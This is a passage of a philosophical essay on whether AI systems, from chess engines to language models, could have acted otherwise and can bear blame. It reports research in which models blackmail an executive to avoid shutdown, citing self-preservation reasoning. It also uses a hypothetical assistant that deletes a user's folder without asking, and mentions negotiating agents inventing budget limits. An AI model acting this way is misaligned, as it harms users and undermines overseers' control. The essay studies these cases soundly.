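| It could have kept the bishop, because it does so in most similar positions. | A record of its play |
| It would have kept the bishop with a larger table. | The design stance, and test runs like Regan's |
| It would have kept the bishop with another minute to think. | The design stance, and a test run that might show the opposite |
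| It could have kept the bishop in exactly the same state. | Nothing, if the program was deterministic |

The intentional stance is most likely to mislead us in the claim about another minute. We expect players to make fewer mistakes when they have longer to think. If Shredder had stopped its search just before the capture of its bishop, a deeper search would probably have helped. But a longer search also puts more positions through the same table, which might replace the wrong score with a correct one or cause another collision. A mistake caused by stopping too early and one caused by a collision look the same on the board, and we would say in both cases that Shredder overlooked something.

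Shredder's blunder was also more isolated than KataGo's, which matters for the broad reading. A collision depends on which scores happen to be in the table, so a small change in the position or the search order would probably have saved the bishop. KataGo fails in a wide range of similar positions. In Dennett's terms, only Shredder's blunder was a fluke, and the programs' owners would have to repair different things.

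### Was a better move within reach?

All these players are bounded optimisers, which pick the best option they can find with limited time, memory and depth of search. Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead in ten seconds and misses a checkmate it would have found at seven. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so without cut-offs the deeper search would take about 30 times as long, or five minutes. With the best possible cut-offs, it would take about √30 times as long, or 55 seconds. If the program had only 30 seconds, it could not have found the checkmate. If it had two minutes, whether it could have found the checkmate depends on how good its cut-offs were, and so on the order in which it examined the moves.

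A predictor who takes the intentional stance toward a chess program can say that it would have defended if she had attacked, and that it would have exchanged pieces if it had wanted a draw. But she can't infer that it could have found a checkmate from the fact that it wanted to win and the rules allowed the checkmate. By that reasoning, every chess program could play perfectly, since the best move is always legal.

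An interpretivist could reply that a good predictor learns a system's limits, just as she learns that a boy is weak at arithmetic. After enough games, she could say, without reading any code, that the program never finds a mate more than six half-moves away, and she would predict its mistakes as well as its good moves. But the program may stop at six because it runs out of time, because its table is too small, or because its programmer set the limit to 6. In the last case, changing one character would let it find the checkmate, while more time would make no difference. She could find out which by giving the program more time or memory and watching what happens, but to think of these experiments she must already know something about how the program works.

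## Do language models choose among alternatives?

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and most other AI assistants, often gives two different answers when asked the same question twice. A chess program that uses no random numbers never does this. The language model's answers differ because of a small, well-understood step in the program that looks more like rolling dice than choosing, so the difference doesn't show that the model had several answers open to it and chose one.

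### Drawing a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes the process as a loop. A neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end.

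The probabilities come from scores. If token *i* has the score *s*<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

P(*i*) = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s*<sub>j</sub>/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. Take the AI assistant from the first section, which deleted a folder that its user wanted to keep. Suppose that just before this, only three words could come next, "delete", "ask" and "keep", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "delete" rises to 87 per cent, and at 2 it falls to 51 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the assistant always deletes.

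Many operators also exclude unlikely tokens. For example, they may limit the sampler to the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds 90 per cent. "Delete" and "ask" together have 91 per cent, so the sampler could never select "keep". If the operator raised the limit to 95 per cent, "keep" would become possible again, although the network would be the same.

A sampler can make the draw in several ways. Chatzi and colleagues use one that separates the random part from the rest, and so do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. At a temperature of 1, the sampler adds a random number *u*<sub>i</sub> to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

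next token = the *i* with the largest *s*<sub>i</sub> + *u*<sub>i</sub>.

The random numbers have to follow the Gumbel distribution. To produce one, the sampler takes a random number *r* between 0 and 1 and calculates −ln(−ln *r*). This noise gives each token exactly the probability in the first formula. Once the noise is fixed, the scores determine the next token.

### New noise or a new prompt

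To ask what else the assistant could have written, we can keep the prompt and draw new noise, or keep the noise and change the prompt. Suppose we add to the prompt that the folder has no backup, and the scores change to 0.5, 2.2 and 1.

| | "delete" | "ask" | "keep" | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 2 + 0.4 = 2.4 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 | "delete" |
| Same prompt, new noise | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | "ask" |
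| Changed prompt, same noise | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 2.2 + 0.9 = 3.1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | "ask" |

The assistant asks in both imagined cases. When only the noise changes, it asks by chance, because the network gives the same scores as before and nothing in the network explains why the assistant asks. When only the prompt changes, it asks because of the information about the backup, so this comparison is about reasons-responsiveness, the property of acting differently when given different relevant reasons.

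A model can respond to reasons without randomness, and the reverse is also possible. At a temperature of zero, the assistant always deletes the folder when given the first prompt and always asks when given the second, so it responds to the reason without any randomness. A program that ignored the prompt and picked one of the three words with fixed probabilities would vary its answers without responding to anything.

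Samplers usually take their noise from a pseudo-random generator, so the exact prior state determines the noise too. On the narrow reading, the assistant therefore could not have asked, just as Taylor and Dennett's chess program could not have castled. Genuinely random noise would make a different output possible, but it would do so even for a sampler with no network attached.

Changing the prompt and drawing new noise at the same time is the easiest experiment, because anyone can do it by typing a new prompt. But a single result is hard to interpret. If the assistant now asks, that may be chance, since it would also ask 24 per cent of the time with the old prompt. Over many runs of each prompt, the share of deletions falls from 67 per cent with the old prompt to 12 per cent with the new one. Ravfogel and colleagues call this kind of evidence interventional. It shows how a change affects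 the model's behaviour in general, whereas a counterfactual is about what would have happened on one occasion.

Knowing the probabilities exactly doesn't settle the counterfactual, as both groups of researchers point out. One possible sampler draws a single number between 0 and 1 and gives each word a share of that range. With the first prompt, "delete" gets everything up to 0.67, "ask" the part from there to 0.91, and "keep" the rest. With the second, "delete" gets only the part up to 0.12, and "ask" the part from there to 0.80. Any number that led to "delete" before now leads to "delete" or "ask", and never to "keep". With a sampler that uses Gumbel noise, "keep" would have replaced "delete" in about 18 per cent of the cases where the assistant deleted the folder. Yet for each prompt, the two samplers have identical word probabilities. So even after running the assistant a million times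 and listing all its beliefs and desires, a user still wouldn't know what it would have done with the second prompt on the day it deleted her folder.

### Keeping the noise

Chatzi and colleagues made such counterfactuals testable by storing the state of the random-number generator so they could reuse the same noise. They asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, for a story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and reaches for its gold, but the island fades away and leaves her with nothing. They then changed her name to Maeve and let the model continue with the same noise. The story stayed the same for a while, but then Maeve wished for her lost love, who came back to her.

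A model's words can depend on the prompt without responding to reasons. For example, changing a character's name might change whether a story ends happily, even though the name is no reason for a happy ending. A test for reasons-responsiveness therefore needs to include irrelevant changes to the prompt as well as relevant ones, and the model should react mainly to the relevant ones.

The researchers also changed single words in answers to 2,000 questions and let two models write the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original when they reused the random noise from sampling the original answer than when they drew new noise. The method accounts for some of this similarity. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that such counterfactuals always make the token that the model actually produced more likely. We also care more about actions than about words, and an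 assistant asks for permission whether it writes "Shall I delete this?" or "Is it all right to delete this?"

In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama generate fictional people for a census. When they changed a person's sex and reused the same sampling noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The counterfactuals revealed an influence of sex on income that didn't show in the original median incomes, which were the same for men and women.

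Ravfogel and colleagues worked out noise that could have produced a given text, then changed the network rather than the prompt. Some changes had unwanted effects. For instance, adjusting how a network represented gender also changed how it completed unrelated sentences. Any experiment that changes a model's internals may likewise change more than the researchers intended.

### Is drawing a word choosing one?

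Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of free will that moral responsibility requires. He thinks a responsible agent must commit itself to its actions, meaning that it can regard them as its own and answer for them. It must also have what Searle called original intentionality, which Keshet calls intrinsic. He thinks language models have neither, and that drawing tokens at random doesn't help, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

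Keshet is right about randomness, because the noise added to the scores is of the same kind whether or not the folder matters. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, adds that ChatGPT's answers vary only because its developers built random parameters into it. Their decision gives the system no agency of its own.

But it doesn't follow that models never choose. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but leaves the network unchanged, so if models choose at all, they must do it when the network computes the scores. Keshet's case against choice at that stage depends on his replies to several objections, one of which is that treating models as having beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour well. He answers that this explains how people anticipate behaviour, but doesn't show that the beliefs mean anything to the model. Dennett would deny that having beliefs requires anything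 further, so this reply works only for someone who already rejects interpretivism.

In his reply to compatibilists, Keshet accepts that free will doesn't require indeterminism and that responding to reasons may be part of it. But he argues that models fail even this test, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour instead of reasons. I don't think correlations and reasons exclude each other. An assistant's scores can come from learning on vast amounts of text and still depend on whether there is a backup, so that it asks when there is none. Keshet could insist that a model must also recognise a reason as a reason, but then he needs to explain how we could tell whether it does.

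He also describes training as learning to predict the next token in text that people wrote, with no sampling. But developers today also use reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This could matter to someone who agrees with Dretske that artefacts can acquire original intentionality by learning.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, tried to test models against a definition of free will based on Dennett's compatibilism. The definition requires a system to weigh its options, act consistently with its values, adjust its decisions when it gets new reasons, and notice and resolve conflicts between its decisions and its values. Porter set the temperature to zero, gave models moral dilemmas, and then introduced personal relationships or social pressure. The models changed their judgements in response to new information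 and inconsistencies, and Porter concluded that they have a degree of free will.

Keshet imagines a model that claims people ought to keep their promises and later defends breaking them, and he thinks it has no capacity to reconcile the two positions. Porter's models, however, did revise their answers when inconsistencies came up. Keshet could reply that they only produced more text, without treating either answer as binding.

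But the test is easy to pass. Porter would have counted the hypothesis as refuted if the models' decisions never changed. A model that gives in to any pressure would also change its decisions, and so would one whose judgements depend on the names of the people in the story, as happened with Captain Maeve's fate. Porter also defines the conflict between decisions and values as a kind of psychological discomfort, but a model's answers can't show that it feels discomfort.

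### The agent in Minecraft

The philosopher Frank Martela gives the most generous answer. According to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, his 2025 paper combines Dennett's intentional stance with List's three conditions of agency, alternatives and control. Martela applies them to Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft using a language model and components for memory, planning and action. Voyager sets itself goals, breaks them into steps and changes its tactics when something goes wrong. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain this behavior is to assume that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that it has "functional free will", which requires neither consciousness nor an exception to physical causation.

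In 2023, van Lier proposed in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* that an agent is something that things can be "up to". She argued that a chatbot like ChatGPT produced meaningful text only as part of a team led by the person who wrote the prompts and corrected the results. Voyager at least answers this earlier doubt, because much more is up to a program that decides for itself what to build next.

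Martela's other example, an assassin drone called Spitenik, is imaginary. It can illustrate what his conditions mean, but it isn't evidence that any real machine meets them, because he decides how it works.

The inference that Voyager has alternatives shares the weakness we found in List's argument, because someone may yet explain Voyager just as well from its code. ZME Science, which interviewed Martela, instead describes the condition as having internal mechanisms, such as deliberation and foresight, that make several options available. Whether Voyager meets this condition depends on what happens inside it. If Voyager always used its pickaxe because one sentence in its instructions mentioned pickaxes, its behavior would usually look just as purposeful, but it would not have deliberated about its tools.

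### Whose beliefs?

Before we can say that an agent had alternatives, we need to know which agent we mean. In a 2023 article in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues suggested that a chatbot is best described as playing a role. In one of their examples, a user plays Twenty Questions with a chatbot. She asks it to think of an object, asks it questions, gives up, and learns that the object was, say, a mouse. If she regenerates the final answer, the object may turn out to be a hamster, which fits all the earlier replies equally well. Unlike the chess player in the previous section, who had already sealed one particular move in her envelope, the chatbot had not settled on an object before it gave its final answer.

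So a player who takes the intentional stance may predict every reply in the game correctly and still be wrong to think the chatbot had a mouse in mind. A model avoids this problem if it first writes its object in private notes and still has those notes when it answers. Many recent models write such notes before they reply.

Role-play also complicates the comparison between two draws of noise. Suppose one draw makes the assistant continue as a careful clerk, and another as a careless one. If the agent is the model, it can play either clerk, but if the agent is the character, the second draw shows what somebody else would have done. Similarly, Ruth's decision to keep a folder would not show that Sally could have kept it.

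In 2023, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann asked whether language models have beliefs at all. They tested two methods that other researchers had proposed for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activations. The methods failed in basic ways. For example, a method that worked on a set of statements could fail on their negations. But Levinstein and Herrmann also reject the argument that a system can't have beliefs if it was trained to predict text, since keeping track of what is true may help it predict. They regard whether models have beliefs as an empirical question.

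Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman approach this question as interpretivists would, by asking which beliefs and desires best explain what ChatGPT does. David Chalmers has recently suggested that we speak of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which a system has if people can interpret its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not it has real ones. This resembles Dennett's remark in 1971 that a predictor could just as well speak of "belief-analogues". Chalmers also asks whether we are talking to the model or to something that exists only within one conversation.

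Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, urge caution about evidence from conversation. In the 1960s, people credited the chatbot ELIZA with understanding because it turned their remarks into questions. Some philosophers reply that this impression fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long conversations with modern models. Freire and colleagues answer that more convincing conversation doesn't prove the impression right, and may make it harder to resist. They accept describing models "as if" they had goals and memory, but want separate evidence for each stronger claim.

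### Rabbit or habit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence of this kind. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They identified internal features that stand for particular words and found that features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

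The researchers then changed these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", though it no longer rhymed. The change had this effect only when they made it at the line break.

Before the sampler drew the first word of the line, the network already represented words that could end it, and the words in between depended on which of these was strongest. This counts against Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. It is also better evidence that the model had options than getting two different answers to the same question.

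Still, the model can have several words ready without comparing them. A minimax program works out what would follow each move, but nobody has shown that the model drafts both lines and prefers one. The line about a habit also came from a slightly different model, as with the adjusted chess network.

Researchers have since disagreed about how common such planning is. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count something as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it, not "a". Among Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, they found that the larger ones planned better in simple tasks like this. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

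*What's the plan?* (2026) calls implicit planning universal and finds it in models with as few as one billion parameters. In its experiments, changing a model's internal values altered the rhyme it produced or its answer to a question. The two papers may disagree less than they seem to, because a model can hold a rhyme in advance, and researchers can replace that rhyme, even if the model does little to prepare the rest of the line. Whether the model prepares the line matters to the question of alternatives, because a model that does so has done something with one option that it didn't do with the others.

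### Reasons on the page

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often listing options and giving reasons for picking one. It would be convenient if we could identify a model's alternatives by reading this text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested whether the reasons in such text affect what models do.

Macar and colleagues used a well-known scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant and learns that an executive is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. For each of four models, the researchers took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They cut each piece off before a particular sentence and had the model rewrite the rest 100 times. Because models often return to an idea after it has been cut, the researchers kept removing it until it no longer reappeared.

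Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four attempts. Removing them had very little effect on the outcome, roughly equivalent to moving a probability from 50 to 53 per cent. Sentences in which the model planned the threatening email had a larger effect. *Thought Anchors* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning about problems with a correct answer, where sentences containing plans or expressions of uncertainty had more influence than those containing calculations.

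From the intentional stance, the obvious explanation of the blackmail is that the model wanted to survive. If so, deleting the sentences about survival from its reasoning should have stopped it from blackmailing Kyle, but mostly it didn't. This is evidence against the explanation, though not conclusive, because whatever state in the network produced those sentences may remain after they are deleted.

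Macar and colleagues also added sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as ones expressing doubt or pointing out other options. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other reasoning had little effect on how often the models blackmailed Kyle. When they instead resampled the model at that point until it expressed the intended idea itself, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped. So a model can be given a plainly stated alternative with little change in what it does. But the same model might easily have raised the alternative itself, and then it would often have acted differently. On the broad reading, this is good evidence that it could have refrained.

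Models can also leave out of their reasoning something that influenced their answer. In another experiment, researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose a piece of reasoning, written with the hint present, that gave the wrong answer without mentioning the professor. They then copied the opening sentences of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer. This effect usually grew gradually, so the hint had influenced many small steps in the reasoning. Models also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often with a hint, so they seem to have reconsidered less often.

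A user who only watches the assistant with the folder can find out how often it deletes things and whether it asks when there is no backup. Suppose that two assistants delete folders equally often. In one, asking is active as a possibility before the assistant writes its first word, and suppressing "delete" makes it ask. In the other, asking is never active as a possibility, and suppressing "delete" makes it delete the folder in a different way. The user would predict the same behavior from both, but their developer would have to treat them differently, as the programmer did with the chess program that undervalued castling and the one that had left it off its list.

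## Does the ability to do otherwise make an AI system responsible?

Suppose the developer finds that, on the broad reading, the assistant could have asked before it deleted the folder. That alone would not justify the user in blaming it. She might rely on the principle of alternative possibilities, according to which a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. But this principle makes the ability a requirement for responsibility, not a guarantee of it, and some philosophers deny that it is even a requirement.

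### The man who never stepped in

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt published the best-known counterexample in 1969. In a common version, Black wants Jones to kill Smith but would rather not get involved, so he waits to see what Jones decides. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make him kill Smith. Jones kills Smith for reasons of his own, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided killing Smith, yet he seems just as guilty as he would have been without Black.

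The main reply is that the story assumes what Frankfurt needs to prove. Black has to know in advance what Jones will decide. Suppose Jones always blushes before he decides to spare someone, and Black watches for the blush. If the absence of a blush guarantees that Jones will decide to kill, something before the decision determined it, and an incompatibilist will deny that Jones is responsible, with or without Black. If it doesn't guarantee this, Jones could still have decided to spare Smith, so he had an alternative. Robert Kane and David Widerker, among others, have made this reply.

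How much the story proves therefore depends on what "could have" means. On the broad reading, Jones could have spared Smith if he would have done so in slightly different circumstances, which is true if Black stays at home but not if Black is waiting. But Black plays no part in Jones's decision, so Jones seems equally guilty either way, and a compatibilist has good reason to give up the principle on this reading. An incompatibilist, who takes the principle narrowly, thinks that if Jones's decision was determined, he had no alternative even without Black, so the comparison gives her no reason to change her mind.

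### An override that never fires

An invented example shows what a Frankfurt case would look like for an AI system. A company that wants to save disk space adds a monitor to its folder assistant. Before the assistant acts on a folder, the monitor runs a copy of the assistant from the same state, with the same random noise. If the copy keeps the folder or asks the user first, the monitor itself deletes the folder. If the copy deletes the folder, the monitor does nothing. One day the copy deletes a folder, the assistant does the same, and the monitor doesn't intervene.

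The monitor can predict exactly what the assistant will do, so it doesn't need a sign such as a blush. But this works only because the assistant is deterministic once we fix the noise, so an incompatibilist would deny that it was responsible even without the monitor. The example is more useful to a compatibilist. With the monitor running, the folder would have disappeared whatever the user had written, but if she had mentioned that there was no backup, the assistant itself might have asked first. A second assistant might delete every folder it finds. With the monitor running, users would lose the same folders with either assistant, and an engineer would have to switch off the monitor to tell the assistants apart.

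John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza judge such cases by holding fixed the mechanism that actually produced the action and asking whether it would respond to reasons. Here the mechanism is the assistant, not the monitor, so the first assistant passes and the second fails, although neither could have saved the folder. Overrides in real machines are usually there to prevent harm, but the same method applies. To find out whether a car's driving program deserves credit for stopping in time, engineers would have to see what it does with the automatic emergency brake switched off.

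### What Deep Blue lacks

A system can respond to reasons and still not be a candidate for blame. Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, compares Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that had just won a game against Kasparov, with HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills members of a spaceship's crew. Dennett counts Deep Blue as an intentional system with beliefs and desires about the game. He credits it with the win, since its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, didn't find the winning moves. At one point Deep Blue captured a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, which Dennett thinks Hsu would never have dared to do.

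But there is nothing to blame Deep Blue for. It couldn't consider cheating, and chess offered it no other way to do wrong. A human grandmaster might deserve blame for winning if he could have saved a life by losing. Losing moves were open to Deep Blue too, in the sense that they were legal and it could examine them, but it had no representation of human lives. A system can have many options without being able to represent any moral difference between them.

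Dennett thinks that to be responsible, Deep Blue would need far more knowledge of the world, including at least a little understanding of human life. It would also have to be a higher-order intentional system, one with beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line twice, but its designers built this in, and it can't notice a bad habit in its own play and decide to change it. HAL, by contrast, remarks that it can't shake a suspicion, and it may not mean what it says about its enthusiasm for the mission. Today's language models also produce sentences about their own beliefs and aims, but these are weak evidence of higher-order states, since removing a model's statements about its own survival had very little effect on whether it blackmailed someone.

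Even a machine that met Dennett's conditions might have an excuse, and he considers insanity, brainwashing and duress. To decide whether someone has been brainwashed, we ask whether new evidence and arguments can still change his mind. Someone under duress can usually do otherwise, but only by accepting a harm that we don't expect people to accept, so he escapes at least part of the blame. HAL killed after the crew planned to disconnect it. If it didn't know that they could switch it on again, it may have believed it was defending its life. None of these excuses depends on whether HAL could have done otherwise in exactly the same state, as we would expect from Dennett's 1984 argument that this isn't what people want to know.

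Dennett also denies that a machine's history matters in itself. He expects that engineers could produce something like HAL only through years of learning, but they could then copy the result. In principle, they could write it by hand and give it a made-up past, and it would have the same moral standing. Some critics of List would reject this, because they say that a goal a developer wrote into a system can't be the system's own.

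List holds that claim 4 could be true of a machine that isn't responsible for anything, because the machine can't think morally. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) finds a similar separation in Dennett and compares AI systems with infants and complex animals, which have intentions but aren't moral agents.

### Putting a number on intent

After an accident, investigators may want to know how much a system could have done to prevent it and whether the system was aiming at it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose a way to measure both. Let P be the probability of an event, such as a collision, under the system's actual policy. Let P<sub>max</sub> and P<sub>min</sub> be the highest and lowest probabilities that any available policy would give it. Then

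scope of agency = P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>

intention quotient = (P − P<sub>min</sub>) / (P<sub>max</sub> − P<sub>min</sub>).

The scope measures how much the choice of policy matters, and the quotient measures how close the system came to making the event as likely as possible. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say there is evidence of intentional behaviour only when both are high. Across a series of moments, they average the quotients, giving more weight to moments with a larger scope.

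They tried this on a simulated accident in which a car hits a pedestrian at a crossing. The road is slippery, and a parked truck blocks the view. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the ice, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 scenarios, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope 0.50, which they count as evidence that the car hit the pedestrian intentionally. A second car had a quotient of 0.53, and they still could not reach a conclusion about it after 100 scenarios. A third had a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intent. As with Austin's putts, the useful evidence came from varying the conditions, since nobody could have told the three cars apart with any confidence from the original scenario alone.

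The investigator has to decide which policies count as available. In the simulation, Cano Córdoba and colleagues left out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because they thought the comparison would be unfair. An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on such decisions. A car nears a crossing. The probability of a collision is 0.8 if it accelerates, 0.7 if it keeps its speed, 0.3 if it slows gently and 0.1 if it brakes hard. The car keeps its speed. The example uses the simulation's thresholds, 0.5 for the scope and 0.75 for the quotient.

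| Available policies | Scope | Quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86 | Evidence of intent |
| All four, plus swerving at the pedestrian, which makes a collision certain | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 | Not enough evidence |
| Only accelerating and keeping its speed | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 | 0 / 0.1 = 0 | Not enough evidence |

Adding a more lethal policy to the options considered makes the same car seem less blameworthy. Leaving out the two policies that slow it down makes it seem almost powerless. Omitting them would be right if the brakes had failed, but not if the brakes work and the program never uses them. The chess program whose bug left castling off its list of moves is a similar case.

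The scope doesn't depend on the car's own policy. A brick on the accelerator has the same scope as an excellent driving program in the same car. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, calls the scope "agency". But like McCarthy and Hayes's definition of "can", it measures what the controls make possible, not whether the thing at the controls is an agent.

A high quotient can also occur without an intent to hit people. A car whose only goal is to arrive quickly will rarely brake, so it may make collisions nearly as likely as a car whose goal is to hit people. Testing more scenarios would help distinguish these goals if some scenarios required different actions for each. But Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the system believes, and partly for this reason they claim only incomplete evidence of intent.

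### Degrees of blame

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in a way that separates a car that hits someone because it is in a hurry from one that does so in order to kill. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The hurried car didn't intend the collision, because it would have kept its speed anyway, whereas the murderous car would have had no reason to. However, to apply the definition we need to know what the car wants, and we can't determine that from its behaviour alone.

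The paper also holds that an agent intends an action only if at least two actions were possible, so a person with epilepsy doesn't intend a seizure. By this definition, a chess program with one legal reply to a check doesn't intend its reply. Someone who acts with a gun to his head intends the action only if the modeller counts sacrificing his life as an option.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame separately. Let *d* be the amount by which another action would have reduced the probability of the bad outcome, and let *c* be the extra cost of that action to the agent, or zero if it would have cost no more. Then

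blame relative to that action = *d* × (*N* − *c*) / *N*,

where *N* is a number larger than the cost of any action. The larger *N* is, the less costs count as an excuse. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the highest result for any alternative. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, *d* is 1, but *c* may be so large that Bob deserves hardly any blame.

In the invented example, suppose braking hard has an extra cost of 2, because it might injure a passenger, and slowing gently has an extra cost of 0.5. If *N* is 10, hard braking gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and gentle slowing gives 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, so the car's degree of blameworthiness is 0.48. If *N* is 4, the results are 0.30 and 0.35, so someone who gives costs this much weight will blame the car less, and mainly for failing to slow gently.

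The probabilities are those the agent had, or should have had, before acting, so a drunk driver can't escape blame by pointing out that he felt safe. In Frankfurt's story, if Jones is certain that Black would make him kill Smith anyway, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he causes and intends it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and compare Jones to a man who votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install whatever the result. But if Jones has no reason to suspect that Black exists, his degree of blameworthiness may be close to 1.

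The intention quotient is undefined in the case of the folder monitor. The folder ends up gone whatever policy the assistant follows, so the scope is 0 and the quotient is 0 divided by 0. An investigator would need to include scenarios in which the monitor is off, much as Fischer and Ravizza would recommend.

Neither measure can show that a system could have chosen differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set determinism aside and assume that agents always have choices. They intervene on the agent's action to work out what an alternative would have led to. High blameworthiness therefore means that another action would have helped a great deal at a reasonable cost, provided the agent could have taken it.

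### Who answers for the machine

Courts already ascribe intent to companies, which have no minds, by treating what employees know and intend as the company's own. In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay argue that courts can also treat the conduct of AI systems as intentional for particular legal purposes. In their view, legal intent has never been just a report of someone's inner state. In a 1954 American case, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because a reasonable person would have taken his words and behaviour seriously.

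Gervais and Nay appeal to the intentional stance because predicting complex AI systems by describing their mechanisms is no longer practical. This is claim 1, and their argument requires little more. They set aside Searle's point about derived intentionality because the law openly relies on derived intent whenever it deals with a company.

They also report two experiments. In 50 trials, an AI agent had to build a server despite missing files, blocked ports and other obstacles, and it never switched to a different goal. In 100 negotiations over software licences, agents made up budget limits that weren't in their instructions. These results are evidence of persistence and inventive tactics, but not of an ability to choose otherwise. With little human guidance, an AI coding tool designed and ran the experiments and did the initial evaluation, so they need to be repeated independently.

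Ascribing intent to a system doesn't make it a legal person. If a firm lets a system negotiate the best terms it can get, and the system makes a surprising offer, the firm will generally have to honour it, as it would if an employee with the same authority had made it. The system acquires no rights or duties. Gervais and Nay deny that this effectively treats the system as a person. They argue that a finding of intent in one area of law doesn't carry over to the others, and that the liability always falls on a human being or an organisation.

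Criminal law is harder because a conviction expresses moral blame. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy has proposed direct criminal liability for AI systems. Gervais and Nay reject this because nobody can meaningfully punish, deter or shame a machine. They focus instead on the people who released it. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, someone is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A developer who knows that an assistant often deletes files without asking, and still supplies it to hospitals, might be reckless even if he didn't foresee which records would disappear.

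Gervais and Nay divide responsibility among the people who develop a system, deploy it, build it into other products and use it. Such divisions can leave everyone with very little blame, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a group of fishermen. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, he can expect his own restraint to make little difference, so his degree of blameworthiness is low, even though together they could have saved the fish. Companies that share an AI system can likewise say that their own restraint would have made little difference, and they can also blame the system's autonomy. Gervais and Nay think courts can reject the second excuse by treating the system's conduct as intentional and attributing it to the people behind it. Courts would still have to decide how much responsibility each of those people bears.

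American product law has its own version of "could have done otherwise", which applies to a product's design rather than its choices. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Courts long treated software as information, which this rule generally didn't cover, but that is changing. After a fourteen-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot took his own life, a federal court in Florida refused to treat the chatbot as merely a neutral tool and considered how the company had designed it.

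In the case of the deleted folder, the developer could have made the assistant ask before every deletion, and the company that deployed it could have kept backups or withheld permission to delete. A court can weigh the burden of each precaution against how much it would have reduced the risk, without deciding whether the assistant had a choice.
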